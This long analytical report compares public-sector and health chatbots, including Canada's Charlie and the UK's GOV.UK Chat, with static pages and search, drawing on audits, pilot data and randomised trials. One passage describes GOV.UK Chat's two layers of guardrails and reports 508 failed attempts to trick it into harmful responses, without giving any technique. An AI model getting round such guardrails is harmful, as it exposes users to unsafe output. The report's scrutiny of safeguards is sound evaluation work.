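| Real callers' general questions, accurate | 50% | 89% | 80% |
| Real callers' questions about their accounts, accurate | 93% | 98% | 71% |

The agents' 17% on individual taxes is lower than Charlie's two out of six, but that doesn't mean Charlie was better. The auditors don't say that the agents and the chatbots faced the same questions, and only two of Charlie's six questions were about individual taxes. The figures do show that a telephone call is not a safe standard for judging a chatbot. The auditors also waited an average of 33 minutes to reach an agent on their 150 calls to the general lines. Over the 2024–25 financial year, the agency sent 8.6 million calls to automated services without offering the caller a person.

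The table also shows that the choice of questions can greatly affect the results. In all three subjects, agents scored between 26 and 33 percentage points higher on the general questions that real callers asked than on the ones the auditors picked. Only about a fifth of the calls that agents answer are general, so each figure for real callers is probably based on about ten calls and could be quite inaccurate. Still, the gaps are large and all in the same direction. If journalists' questions are harder than ordinary ones to a similar degree, most users of MyCity and America.gov got better answers than the press reports suggest.

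That one-fifth share also limits how much any public information channel could help the agency's callers. Most of them wanted help with their own account, such as the status of an application, which neither Charlie nor a static page could look up.

The audit didn't check whether the agency's web pages had the right answers to the six questions, and readers can't check for themselves because the report doesn't print the questions. Since the other chatbots got five right, most of the answers were probably public somewhere, though not necessarily on the agency's website.

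The agency has since moved to generated answers. In October 2025 it already had a generative chatbot on the government's website that drew on 6,000 of its pages. It planned to raise that to more than 18,000 by early November, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), prepared for a parliamentary hearing. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) reports that Charlie itself became generative that November. The agency says the new version was about 90% accurate in tests before release, while Charlie had met a 70% threshold in earlier internal testing. The auditors' score of two out of six came from the older version, so it doesn't measure how accurate Charlie is now.

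The audit gives a reason to be careful with the 90% figure for the chatbot. Since 2019 the agency had reported accuracy and quality rates of over 87% for its telephone agents, based on staff reviews of recorded calls. The auditors checked a sample of those reviews and found that staff had missed errors and omissions. The agency had rated every business tax call in the sample accurate and complete, but the auditors judged 90% of them accurate and only 50% complete. In another case, an assessor checked one of an agent's answers and marked the call accurate, although the other answers were wrong. If the agency marked its chatbot in the same way, an answer could pass while leaving out an exception that changes the result.

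The agency also says it can't confirm Charlie's accuracy in real use without reviewing all of its millions of interactions. But it could get a good estimate from a sample. If independent experts marked 1,000 randomly chosen answers and found 90% of them accurate, the true figure would very probably be within two percentage points of that.

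## The GOV.UK Chat pilots

The UK government has graded samples of its chatbot's answers to real users' questions and compared the chatbot with the website it draws on. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built GOV.UK Chat, ran the pilots and decided which results to publish. GDS's evidence covers far more questions than the outside tests of MyCity, America.gov and Charlie, but it comes from the organisation that wants the chatbot to succeed.

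### From prototype to app

GDS produced its first prototype in July 2023 and tested it in five phases, each closer to real use. The first three were internal, the fourth involved a dozen users, and GDS invited 1,000 people to the fifth. The prototype used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. It took in whole pages, so it sometimes failed when a page was too long. It also invented information in a few cases, mostly when the question was ambiguous or inappropriate. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. Even so, of the 157 people surveyed, nearly 70% found the responses useful and just under 65% were satisfied.

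The first large pilot began on the GOV.UK website in November 2024. GDS linked to Chat from selected business pages (30, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*) and let people in from a waiting list. This version ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. HMRC tax experts helped score the answers during development, according to GDS's *We’re running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). In all, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions.

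By the second pilot, in October 2025, GDS had switched to Anthropic's Claude models and moved Chat into the GOV.UK app. It gave 641 people a test version of the iPhone app, and they asked 2,670 questions in four weeks.

GDS then opened Chat to all users of the app on March 26, 2026, without publicity. By the official launch on May 14, more than 7,800 people had asked more than 15,000 questions, and GDS reported the same level of performance as in the pilot. That is about 300 questions a day and two per person. Volunteers in the app pilot had asked four each, so they were probably keener than ordinary users.

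Most people who use GOV.UK still can't use Chat on the pages they are reading. GDS's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025) set out a plan to put Chat across the website after the app, and in March 2026 GDS expected to start testing ways to do that later in the year. Departments use a web version for testing, according to *Support GOV.UK Chat*, but in July LITRG found that the public could still reach Chat only through the app. GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (August 2026) still calls Chat experimental and mentions no new website test.

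### What happens to a question

GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and Chat draws on about 100,000 of them. Before any text goes into Chat's index, software removes document types that are likely to contain personal data and others that don't suit a chatbot. This leaves out some useful material. LITRG points out that Chat doesn't use HMRC's manuals, the detailed guidance the tax authority writes for its own staff.

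The software splits the remaining pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages, about seven per page. Each passage keeps the headings above it and a description of its page. When a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to the index, so a corrected deadline should reach Chat quickly.

GOV.UK Chat first runs a simple check and rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. A language model then classifies the message and can return a greeting, decline to give advice, search for an answer or ask the person to clarify. GDS added clarifying questions after the web pilot, in which some people got no answer because of how they had phrased their question.

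Clarifying questions help when the wording is ambiguous, but a clearly worded question can still lack a fact that changes the answer. The person who asked about tax-free childcare on a £99,000 income worded the question clearly, but Chat didn't ask about other income, even though it could already ask clarifying questions.

Next, Chat searches for passages close in meaning to the question and reorders them using weights for each document type, which GDS designed to favour current and relevant guidance. Claude writes the answer, under instructions to rely only on GOV.UK guidance and to cite the pages it uses. If those pages cover only part of the question, Chat gives a partial answer and points to the nearest guidance. Chat also uses the person's earlier messages, which can make its answers less accurate when the subject changes. The official guide, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), tells users that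 clearing old chats will make answers more accurate.

Chat has two sets of guardrails. One blocks unsuitable questions before the model writes anything. The other uses a language model to check the finished answer for tone, quality and anything that amounts to advice. A writer for Which? seems to have triggered both when asking how to reduce inheritance tax. Chat first replied that it couldn't give advice or couldn't answer. On the third attempt, it said its response hadn't met the content guidelines and suggested rephrasing the question, which didn't help. A static page on inheritance tax would at least have given a reader the rules.

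GDS counted 508 attempts in the two pilots to get past Chat's guardrails and trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response, and reports that all of them failed. If these attempts were typical, probably fewer than about 0.6% of similar ones would succeed. More skilful attackers might do better, and DSIT accepts that it can't guarantee that every attempt will fail.

All this takes time, and the average answer took 10.7 seconds in the figures GDS published in March 2026. When GDS asked 144 people to try answers at four speeds, satisfaction rose as the answers came faster. GDS could show the first part of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, as many commercial chatbots do. People liked this in tests, but GDS would have to redesign some of the guardrails, presumably because people would read part of the answer before the finished version could be checked.

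### How GDS tested it

The two pilots used different methods, and the samples behind individual findings are much smaller than the number of users.

| Evidence | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084, from 419 conversations | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Usage data | 4,764 user journeys | All 641 users |
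| Close study | 15 people kept diaries for a week, with 30 hours of interviews and observation | 12 people observed |
| Set tests | 99 people, five timed tasks each | 144 people, answers at different speeds |

The 73% of respondents who found Chat useful almost certainly come from the 45 survey responses in the app pilot. GDS attributes the figure to a follow-up survey of app users without giving the number of replies. However, 33 out of 45 is 73%, and 29 out of 45 matches the 64% who said they were satisfied in the same survey.

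The 45 people who responded were 7% of those in the app pilot. If they were a random sample, the true share who found Chat useful could be from about 59% to 84%. They probably weren't, since people who reply to a survey may like the product more, or less, than those who ignore it. The web survey had 576 responses, but GDS didn't include a usefulness score from it in its summary of the pilots.

Users' ratings had also barely changed since 2023, when nearly 70% found the much cruder prototype useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The samples are too small to rule out a real improvement. Ratings are also a poor guide to accuracy, because someone who gets a confident wrong answer may still be satisfied.

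### Right, flawed and unanswered

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% in its latest, across all topics. It also reports that Chat now answers 88% of the questions within its remit. The 90% can't be a share of all in-scope questions if only 88% of them get an answer, so it presumably applies to the questions that Chat answers. On that reading, 100 in-scope questions produce these results:

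accurate answers = 100 × 0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 79

flawed answers = 100 × 0.88 × 0.10 ≈ 9

no answer = 100 × 0.12 = 12

Some of the nine flawed answers are incomplete rather than false. GDS explains that the answers that fail often address only part of the question. It rates an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, which is a stricter test than most benchmarks use. An incomplete answer can still do as much harm as a false one if it leaves out something like the self-employed parent's averaging rule.

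The rise from 76% to 90% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of questions the earlier version answered, because a chatbot can raise its accuracy by declining more of the difficult ones. Suppose the earlier version answered all 100 questions, giving 76 accurate answers and 24 flawed ones. The new version would then have given only three more accurate answers, but flawed answers would have fallen from 24 to nine, and 12 people would now get no answer. That would still be better for a public service, provided those 12 people look elsewhere.

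The answer rate also depends on which questions GDS counts as in scope. If it treats the inheritance tax question as a request for advice, Which?'s failed attempts don't lower the 88%. In the app pilot, GDS reviewed 1,338 in-scope questions out of the 2,670 that people asked. If those were all the in-scope questions and not a sample, about half of the questions were out of scope, and only about 40% of all questions got an accurate answer.

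Some of the rest would have been greetings or attempts at misuse, but GDS also found that people wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information. In the public comments under its December 2025 blog post about the future of Chat, people asked GDS to change a phone number, cancel a visa application and fix a childcare account login. GDS is working on a way to pass such people from Chat to a department's own support staff.

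Outside GDS, HMRC's experts scored answers and the AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards. In March 2026 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the House of Lords that the government assesses Chat's effectiveness through user testing and "independent evaluation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But GDS's published accuracy scores are its own, based on expert marking and automated tools, and it has not released the questions or the marked answers.

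Who marks the answers matters, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as a good one. Dan Neidle, a tax expert, told The Times that Chat gave misleading answers to tax questions. One concerned the income limit for tax-free childcare (Horton, 2026, *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot*). DSIT rejected the criticism and told the trade press that Chat had responded appropriately (National Technology News, *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). If GDS's markers agree with DSIT, the 90% could include an answer that leaves out the income limit. LITRG judged Chat to be less than 90% accurate on tax, although its sample was small.

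GDS also states that Chat scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures. The CitizenQuery-UK benchmark didn't test Chat, so its results can't be used to check this claim. According to Public Sector Network, a minister went further and told The Times that Chat was "much more accurate than the human context". None of the methods GDS lists for the pilots involved asking helpline staff the same questions.

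### Browsing, search and Chat

Research from the web pilot showed that Chat was faster and easier to use than browsing GOV.UK, but only comparable to using GOV.UK Search, according to the transparency record DSIT published in October 2025.

Browsing through menus and lists of topics is a weak comparison for Chat because most people don't reach GOV.UK pages that way. GDS's *What we learned from the 7th round of GOV.UK benchmarking* (2018) reported that the majority of visitors came from an outside search engine and didn't land on the homepage. Search is the more realistic alternative, and it leads to the same static pages that Chat summarises. If Chat is no faster or easier than search, its generated answers need to offer some other benefit.

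DSIT also reports that users found Chat a better starting point than search or browsing for exploring a topic, because it can combine several pages in one answer. GDS gives the example of someone who has just had a baby and asks what help is available. The answer involves HMRC, the Department for Work and Pensions and the Department for Education, and a search would return their pages separately. Someone who only wants to know the passport fee has much less to gain.

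GDS has not published the task times or success rates behind the comparison. The 99 people in the usability tests made at most 495 timed attempts in total, which would be enough for a rough comparison. But it is not clear how many of those attempts used Chat and how many used search, or even whether the comparison came from these tests.

Success rates described as "comparable" could also differ by enough to matter. Suppose half the attempts used Chat, half used search, and about 70% succeeded. The margin of error on the difference between the two success rates would be about eight percentage points, and probably more because each person made several attempts. GDS could then find no clear difference even if one channel helped one more person in every 15 or 20.

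The timings also depend on whether participants checked Chat's answers. GDS advises users to follow the links under each answer before acting on it, which adds to the time. If the timing ended when participants got Chat's answer, the tests measured a quicker way of using Chat than the one GDS recommends.

Chat has changed since the web pilot, when it ran on OpenAI's models and couldn't ask clarifying questions. The current version is more accurate, which should help it compete with search, but GDS says the newest models are slower than their predecessors.

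The government's publicity has focused on comparisons that favour Chat. GDS's first headline finding from the pilots was that Chat offers a faster way to get answers. The launch announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support with new AI tool* (2026), contrasts Chat with calling a helpline or "getting lost searching through 80,000 web pages". Neither mentions that Chat and search performed about the same. Chat may well be quicker than a telephone queue, but whether it reduces calls, and therefore costs, is a separate question.

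GDS cites figures from Ofcom, the communications regulator, showing that three-quarters of online adults read AI-generated search summaries at least sometimes. Someone who searches online for a benefit may therefore get a generated answer, possibly drawn from less reliable websites, before reaching GOV.UK. In its 2018 benchmarking, GDS started one group of people on Google and another on GOV.UK, and measured failure rates and time taken. Repeating that test with a third group using Chat would show whether Chat improves on what people do now.

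### Trust in the crown logo

GDS found in 2023 that some users played down or dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. In research the following year, some people thought an answer could be wrong only if they had made a mistake in their question. Others thought answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and some were confident they would spot any error.

The second belief is sensible for a static page, which officials have checked, but not for text a model has just written. Both appear under the same crown logo, which users told the Government Digital Service (GDS) made Chat look trustworthy. GDS tried to set Chat apart with an avatar, animation and the word "experimental". Commenting on GDS's 2024 post, a reader from Wirral Council asked why it would use any tool that might damage a reputation it had spent years building. GDS replied that accuracy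 had improved steadily since 2023 and that a trial would help it find the remaining problems.

Warnings on the start page didn't work well enough, and neither did a separate page before the chat began. GDS then put the warnings into the chat as short messages that appeared one at a time. The messages explained that Chat could present false information confidently, and users had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more". After this change, just under 80% of research participants understood that Chat's answers could be inaccurate. GDS says this was a lot higher than before, but it gives no earlier figure and had worded the earlier question slightly differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

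About one participant in five still didn't understand that Chat could be wrong. If that share held among users today, about two of the nine flawed answers in every 100 in-scope questions would go to such people.

The warnings in the app are shorter. GDS now uses three screens, which cover what Chat is for, mistakes and checking, and how it uses people's data. GDS hasn't reported how many people understand the risk after seeing them. Some users have said Chat seems more capable than they expected from a government chatbot, which could lead them to trust it more.

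Someone can also understand the warning and still not check the answer. The links under each answer go to the pages Chat used, and GDS expects major differences between the answer and the page to be clear. A false statement may be easy to catch that way, but an omission is harder because the person has to read the whole page and recognise that a rule missing from the answer applies to them. GDS hasn't published how often people opened the links, though the 4,764 user journeys it analysed in the web pilot might show this.

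## Randomised trials against search and written health material

A randomised trial assigns people at random to use the chatbot or something else. This spreads keen users roughly evenly across the groups, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the channel. Neither the benchmarks nor GDS's published pilot results include such a comparison. Most trials so far concern health, politics or shopping, and one compared a chatbot directly with government web pages.

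### A chatbot against a government page

Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, studied 1,297 parents in the US, the UK and Canada. Their children were old enough for the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical and some throat cancers, but, as far as the parents knew, had not had it. The team recruited the parents in March and April 2025 and assigned them to four groups.

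One group got no message. A second read official material from their own country, which was 589 to 680 words long and stayed on screen for at least three minutes. The other two groups talked to a GPT-4o chatbot for at least three minutes. One version wrote in the model's default style, with paragraphs and bullet points, and the "conversational" version kept each message to three sentences.

The researchers instructed both chatbots to encourage vaccination and told them the main reason each parent was holding back. The pages had a similar purpose, and the American ones included "Reasons to Get Vaccinated". The trial therefore compared two ways of persuading people. Its main outcome was how likely parents thought they were to vaccinate the child within 12 months, on a scale from 0 to 100, rather than how much they had learned.

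Parents began with an average score of 27. The researchers reported the effects as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations:

d = (average score in the group − average score with no message) / standard deviation

The analysis adjusted for each parent's starting score. The standard deviation of the change in parents' scores was about 25 points, so a d of 0.53 is a rise of roughly 13 points.

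| | No message | Government pages | Default chatbot | Conversational chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents assigned | 324 | 325 | 324 | 324 |
| Missing from the first results | 10% | 13% | 19% | 19% |
| Effect on intention straight afterwards (d) | – | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| Effect after 15 days | – | Positive | No clear effect | Positive |
| Effect after 45 days | – | Positive (d = 0.17) | No clear effect | No clear effect |

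The pages did at least as well as the chatbots at first, though their lead over the default chatbot was small enough to be chance. The conversational chatbot may have done worse because it gave parents less information, averaging 373 words per parent compared with 821 for the default version. Knowing each parent's main objection gave neither chatbot an advantage over a page that was the same for everyone.

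At 45 days, only the pages still had a clear effect, but that doesn't prove that their effect lasts longer than a chatbot's. One group can differ clearly from the control while another falls just short, even if the two don't differ clearly from each other. The results are also less certain because the researchers recruited fewer parents than planned.

No group reported more vaccinations than the control group. By day 45, 82 parents, about 20 in each group, said their child had got the vaccine, so the trial could easily have missed a rise in uptake from 9% to 13%. Forty-five days is also a short time to arrange an appointment. But clicking a pharmacy booking link takes seconds, and American parents were no more likely to do that either.

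About one in eight parents who opened the survey containing the chatbot dropped out before answering the main question, compared with about one in 32 of those who got the pages. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing scores from those of similar parents who stayed. If the parents who left were the ones the chatbot had annoyed, its true effect was smaller than the table shows. People using a real service can also give up on a conversation, and unlike trial participants, they aren't paid to finish it.

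Two other HPV trials produced better results for chatbots. In *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, talking to GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intention to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did. But Sehgal and colleagues point out that parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and that the researchers measured intention only in the same session.

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in China that gave parents two weeks' access to a chatbot. In the chatbot group, 49.1% consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of parents who got usual care. More of the chatbot group also booked or obtained the vaccine, though stated willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups. In Sehgal's trial, by contrast, intentions rose without any visible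 effect on behaviour. Stated intentions are therefore a poor substitute for measuring behaviour. Hou's team didn't test a good static page, so their result doesn't show that a chatbot was necessary.

### What gets lost in the conversation

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published test of what people get from a medical chatbot. It appeared in Nature Medicine in February 2026, but its data were collected between August and October 2024.

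Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave 1,298 people in the UK up to two scenarios each. Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice.

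Three groups each used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searched the web before answering. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the National Health Service (NHS) site. The control group is therefore a realistic stand-in for people who have to find static pages and rely on them.

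When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The controls had 1.76 times the odds of the chatbot users, which is not the same as being 1.76 times as likely to succeed. If p is the chance of success, then:

odds = p / (1 − p)

The chatbot users' success rate of 34.5% is equivalent to odds of 0.53. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.76 gives odds of 0.93 for the controls, or a success rate of 48%. The controls therefore did much better than the chatbot users, but still named a relevant condition in slightly under half of cases.

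The conversations show where the chatbot users fell behind.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the share fell by 26 percentage points from the first row to the second, and by at least another 34 from the second to the third.

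Much of the first loss probably came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the opening message left out information the model needed, and the person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. A participant with the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described the same dangerous bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. The chatbot correctly told that person to seek emergency care, and told the other to lie down in a dark room.

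The second loss happened after the chatbot gave the right answer. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. At least one participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

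The scoring may also explain part of the fall from 94.9%. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a model that named five conditions had more chances to be right than a participant who named one. The comparison between chatbot users and controls is fairer, because people wrote the final answers in both groups.

A web page may help with the problem seen in the transcripts. A page on gallstones describes where the pain occurs, so a reader can recognise a symptom they wouldn't have thought to mention to a chatbot. Bean and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it fits their results.

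The groups did not differ clearly in their choice of action, which matters more to a patient than the name of the condition. Overall, 43% of answers were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. With about 600 answers in each group, the trial could have missed a difference of around five percentage points in either direction. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases, so even perfect communication would have left many people with the wrong advice.

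People who had used GPT-4o did no better than the controls but were more willing to recommend chatbots for medical questions. A health service that judged its chatbot by satisfaction surveys would have wrongly concluded that it improved results.

The trial also casts doubt on two cheaper ways of testing a chatbot, exam questions and simulated patients. For some conditions, the models scored over 80% on medical exam questions, while the people using them in the trial scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by a language model in place of the participants, named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find hard. This is another reason to doubt Vals AI's gains from conversation, which also came from simulated clients.

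### Would newer models do better?

All three models in Bean's trial date from 2024, and companies have released several generations since. More medical knowledge could improve the advice on what to do, which was often wrong in the older models, but it could hardly help with naming conditions, since the models already did that in nearly 95% of cases when they had all the facts. Users needed a chatbot that asked for the missing symptoms and made clear which of its suggestions mattered most. Newer models may well be better at both, but a benchmark that supplies every fact at the start can't show whether they are.

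No published trial appears to have repeated Bean's comparison with 2026 models or reversed its result. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* might reverse it. The trial enrolled 6,360 people between April and July 2025, almost five times as many as Bean's, and asks them to identify common illnesses and decide what care they need, using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. The model is newer than Bean's, but it is also more than a year old now. The trial's registration describes the design but gives no results.

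Until such results appear, Bean's figures are best read as a measure of one generation of chatbots. The reasons for failure are likely to last longer than the percentages, because even a better model can't use a symptom the user hasn't mentioned unless it prompts the user for it.

### Faster answers and unnoticed errors

Medical scenarios are difficult even for people with good information, so it is easier to see how people treat a chatbot's answer in an earlier experiment that used a simpler task. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked 90 Americans to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. One group used a conventional search tool and the other used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered each question in sentences but couldn't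 hold a conversation.

Four of the five choices were routine. The researchers picked the fifth because GPT-3.5 tended to give one car's cargo space with the back seats up, when the task required the figure with them down.

| | Conventional search | GPT-3.5 tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct on routine choices | 92% | 95% |
| Correct on the difficult choice | 93% | 47% |
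| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

The tool halved the time people took, with no clear difference in accuracy on the routine choices. On the difficult choice, people's accuracy depended on the answers they received. Of the 51 people using the tool, 30 asked only one question about that choice. Seven of them got a correct answer and chose correctly, and 23 got a wrong answer and chose wrongly. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again, even though it was oddly small for the cargo space of a large car. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

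GPT-3.5 is obsolete, but this error resembles the ones that current chatbots make about tax and benefits. The figure was correct for a car with its seats up, just as the ordinary income threshold is correct for a parent who isn't self-employed.

Search users had a better chance of noticing, because they saw several sources. According to *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), a search engine gives people links to inspect, while a language model gives one composed answer whose origin can be harder to see. Search users also did better in a small experiment reported in The Decoder's *Study compares ChatGPT's and Google's search performance and user experience*. People checking a news story with ChatGPT scored 5.83 on average, against 8.37 for those using Google, and the researchers judged that 70.8% of the ChatGPT group relied on it too much.

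Laypeople also struggle to judge answers when that is their only task. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as patients might ask them. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm, but the laypeople gave all three similarly good ratings. With so few raters this is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with the car experiment.

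When researchers leave out the planted errors, chatbots and search perform about equally well. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) describes trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Participants researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and the researchers measured their belief in true and false statements before and after. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, reports that knowledge rose by almost exactly the same amount in both groups. This held even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be more persuasive.

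Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, tested ChatGPT against Google on American crime rates and vaccine safety. People learned more with either tool than with no help, with no substantive difference between the two. Those who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood the material better than Google users. But if that comparison includes only people who chose to engage, the groups were no longer random, and the ChatGPT group may have been more interested to begin with.

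Together, these results suggest that chatbots save time and teach people about as much as search when their answers are right, but that few people notice when an answer is wrong. A chatbot's value therefore depends on how often it errs and how well people would do without it. In the car experiment, search worked very well because anyone could look up a car's dimensions, and 93% of search users got the difficult choice right. Finding the right rule about childcare is probably harder.

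### Warnings about the whole chatbot and about one figure

Most chatbots carry a short notice that they can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings work better. They assigned 500 people to five groups. One group saw only a general disclaimer, and the other four read a series of cards about the risks of language models. The cards differed between groups in whether they dealt specifically with health and whether they explained why errors happen. Each card stayed up for at least five seconds, and people were asked how important they thought it was.

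Everyone then watched the same five prepared conversations on health subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness. Those who had read the cards trusted chatbots 0.45 standard deviations less for health information, and cards about health lowered trust further. But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

The warning's effect varied with what people already knew about AI. Readers who did well on two questions about AI became more confident in their decisions than similar people who saw only the disclaimer. Those who did badly lost more trust and did not gain confidence. People who don't enjoy analytical thinking became less confident. Two questions measure knowledge only roughly. Still, the pattern is awkward for a public service because the people who most need help judging an answer benefited least from the warning.

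Lower trust is useful only when the answer is wrong. If a chatbot is right nine times out of ten, someone who distrusts every answer will mostly reject good information. Zhou and colleagues didn't ask anyone to tell good answers from bad ones, so their experiment can't show whether the cards would have prevented mistakes. GDS's research on its own warnings has the same gap, since it measured whether people understood the risk, not whether they spotted errors.

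Spatharioti and colleagues tried a more specific warning in a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3. A language model gives each possible next fragment of text a probability, and the researchers coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. In one version, they also coloured the more probable figures green. The share of people who got the difficult choice right was 26% without colours, 53% with red alone and 58% with both colours. Most people who saw the colours asked at least one more question, which took longer but often produced the right figure.

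This is the best evidence here that a warning can change decisions, but the researchers chose a favourable case, in which the model's wrong figure also had a low probability. A model can also give a wrong figure a high probability, and the figure would then have appeared in green. Even with the warnings, more than four people in ten made the wrong choice.

Colouring would also not reveal omissions. If a chatbot leaves out the averaging rule for self-employed parents, there is no text to colour red. A line stating what the answer assumes, such as "This applies if you are employed", would be a better safeguard in that case, because the parent could compare it with her own situation without knowing the rule. None of these trials tested such a line.

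### From health and cars to benefits and tax

The trials cover different parts of the route from a question to a good outcome.

| Trial | How people got to the information | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | The researchers put a page or a chatbot in front of them | Willingness to vaccinate and reported vaccinations |
| Bean and colleagues | Controls found their own sources, others got a chatbot | Relevant conditions and the right course of action |
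| Spatharioti and colleagues | The researchers supplied a search tool or a chatbot | The right choice and the time it took |
| Luettgau and colleagues | They did their own research by chatbot or search | Belief in true and false statements |
| Zhou and colleagues | Everyone saw the same conversations | Trust and confidence |

The parents in Sehgal's trial didn't have to find the page, so the trial didn't test the step at which static pages are weakest. It does suggest that a chatbot may add little once people are reading a clear page of about 600 words. A public body that already knows whom to reach, such as parents of two-year-olds, could send them a page like this. The finding about persuasion applies less well to the self-employed parent, who already wants the childcare and needs to know whether she qualifies.

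The political trials come closest to general factual questions, such as what a passport costs or when a tax return is due. The answers to these questions are the same or nearly the same for everyone, and people seem to learn them equally well from a chatbot and from search. GDS similarly found Chat comparable to GOV.UK Search.

Bean's trial is the better guide for questions that depend on a person's circumstances, even though it is about medicine. People left out symptoms because they didn't know which ones mattered. Similarly, a parent who doesn't know that self-employment changes the income test has no reason to mention being self-employed. The problem should be easier to solve for benefits than for illness, because the law sets out which facts decide a claim and most people know their age, income and type of work. A chatbot could ask for those facts every time, whereas the list of symptoms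 that might matter would be too long to ask about.

People probably also rely on wrong answers outside experiments, and may do so more on an official site. Participants in the car experiment had no special reason to trust the tool, yet they accepted a figure that looked wrong. GDS found that some people think an answer on GOV.UK can't be wrong. But someone who will lose money over a mistake may check more carefully than a participant paid $4 to choose between imaginary purchases.

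No trial here gave participants a letter to answer or a form to fill in, though such tasks are a large part of what people want from chatbots. According to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), information seeking, writing and document processing make up 89.5% of what users ask for in conversations about politics and public institutions, and a substantial share of that is paperwork. A chatbot would have its clearest advantage over a static page on these tasks, because a page can explain how to appeal against a benefits decision but can't read the decision letter or draft the appeal.

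## Decision trees and pre-written answers as alternatives

Unlike a static page, a generative chatbot lets people ask questions in their own words and writes new answers to them. A public body can let people ask in their own words without generating new text by using a scripted chatbot, which gives pre-written answers. A trial that compares a generative chatbot with a page or a search engine can't show which of the two features mattered.

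### Conversation with the same text

In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot*, Altay, Schwartz and colleagues tested whether conversation itself makes arguments more persuasive. They prepared replies to the most common arguments against genetically modified food. Some participants saw all the replies at once, and others used a scripted chatbot to pick the ones that interested them. Both groups became much more favourable to the food than people who read a control message, but the researchers found no evidence that the chatbot persuaded people more than the full list did. This fits the HPV trial, in which a chatbot that knew each parent's main objection did no better than official pages.

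The result applies best to questions that have the same answer for everybody. Participants' opinion of a food didn't depend on their age or income, and they could read the whole list, whereas nobody can read all of GOV.UK.

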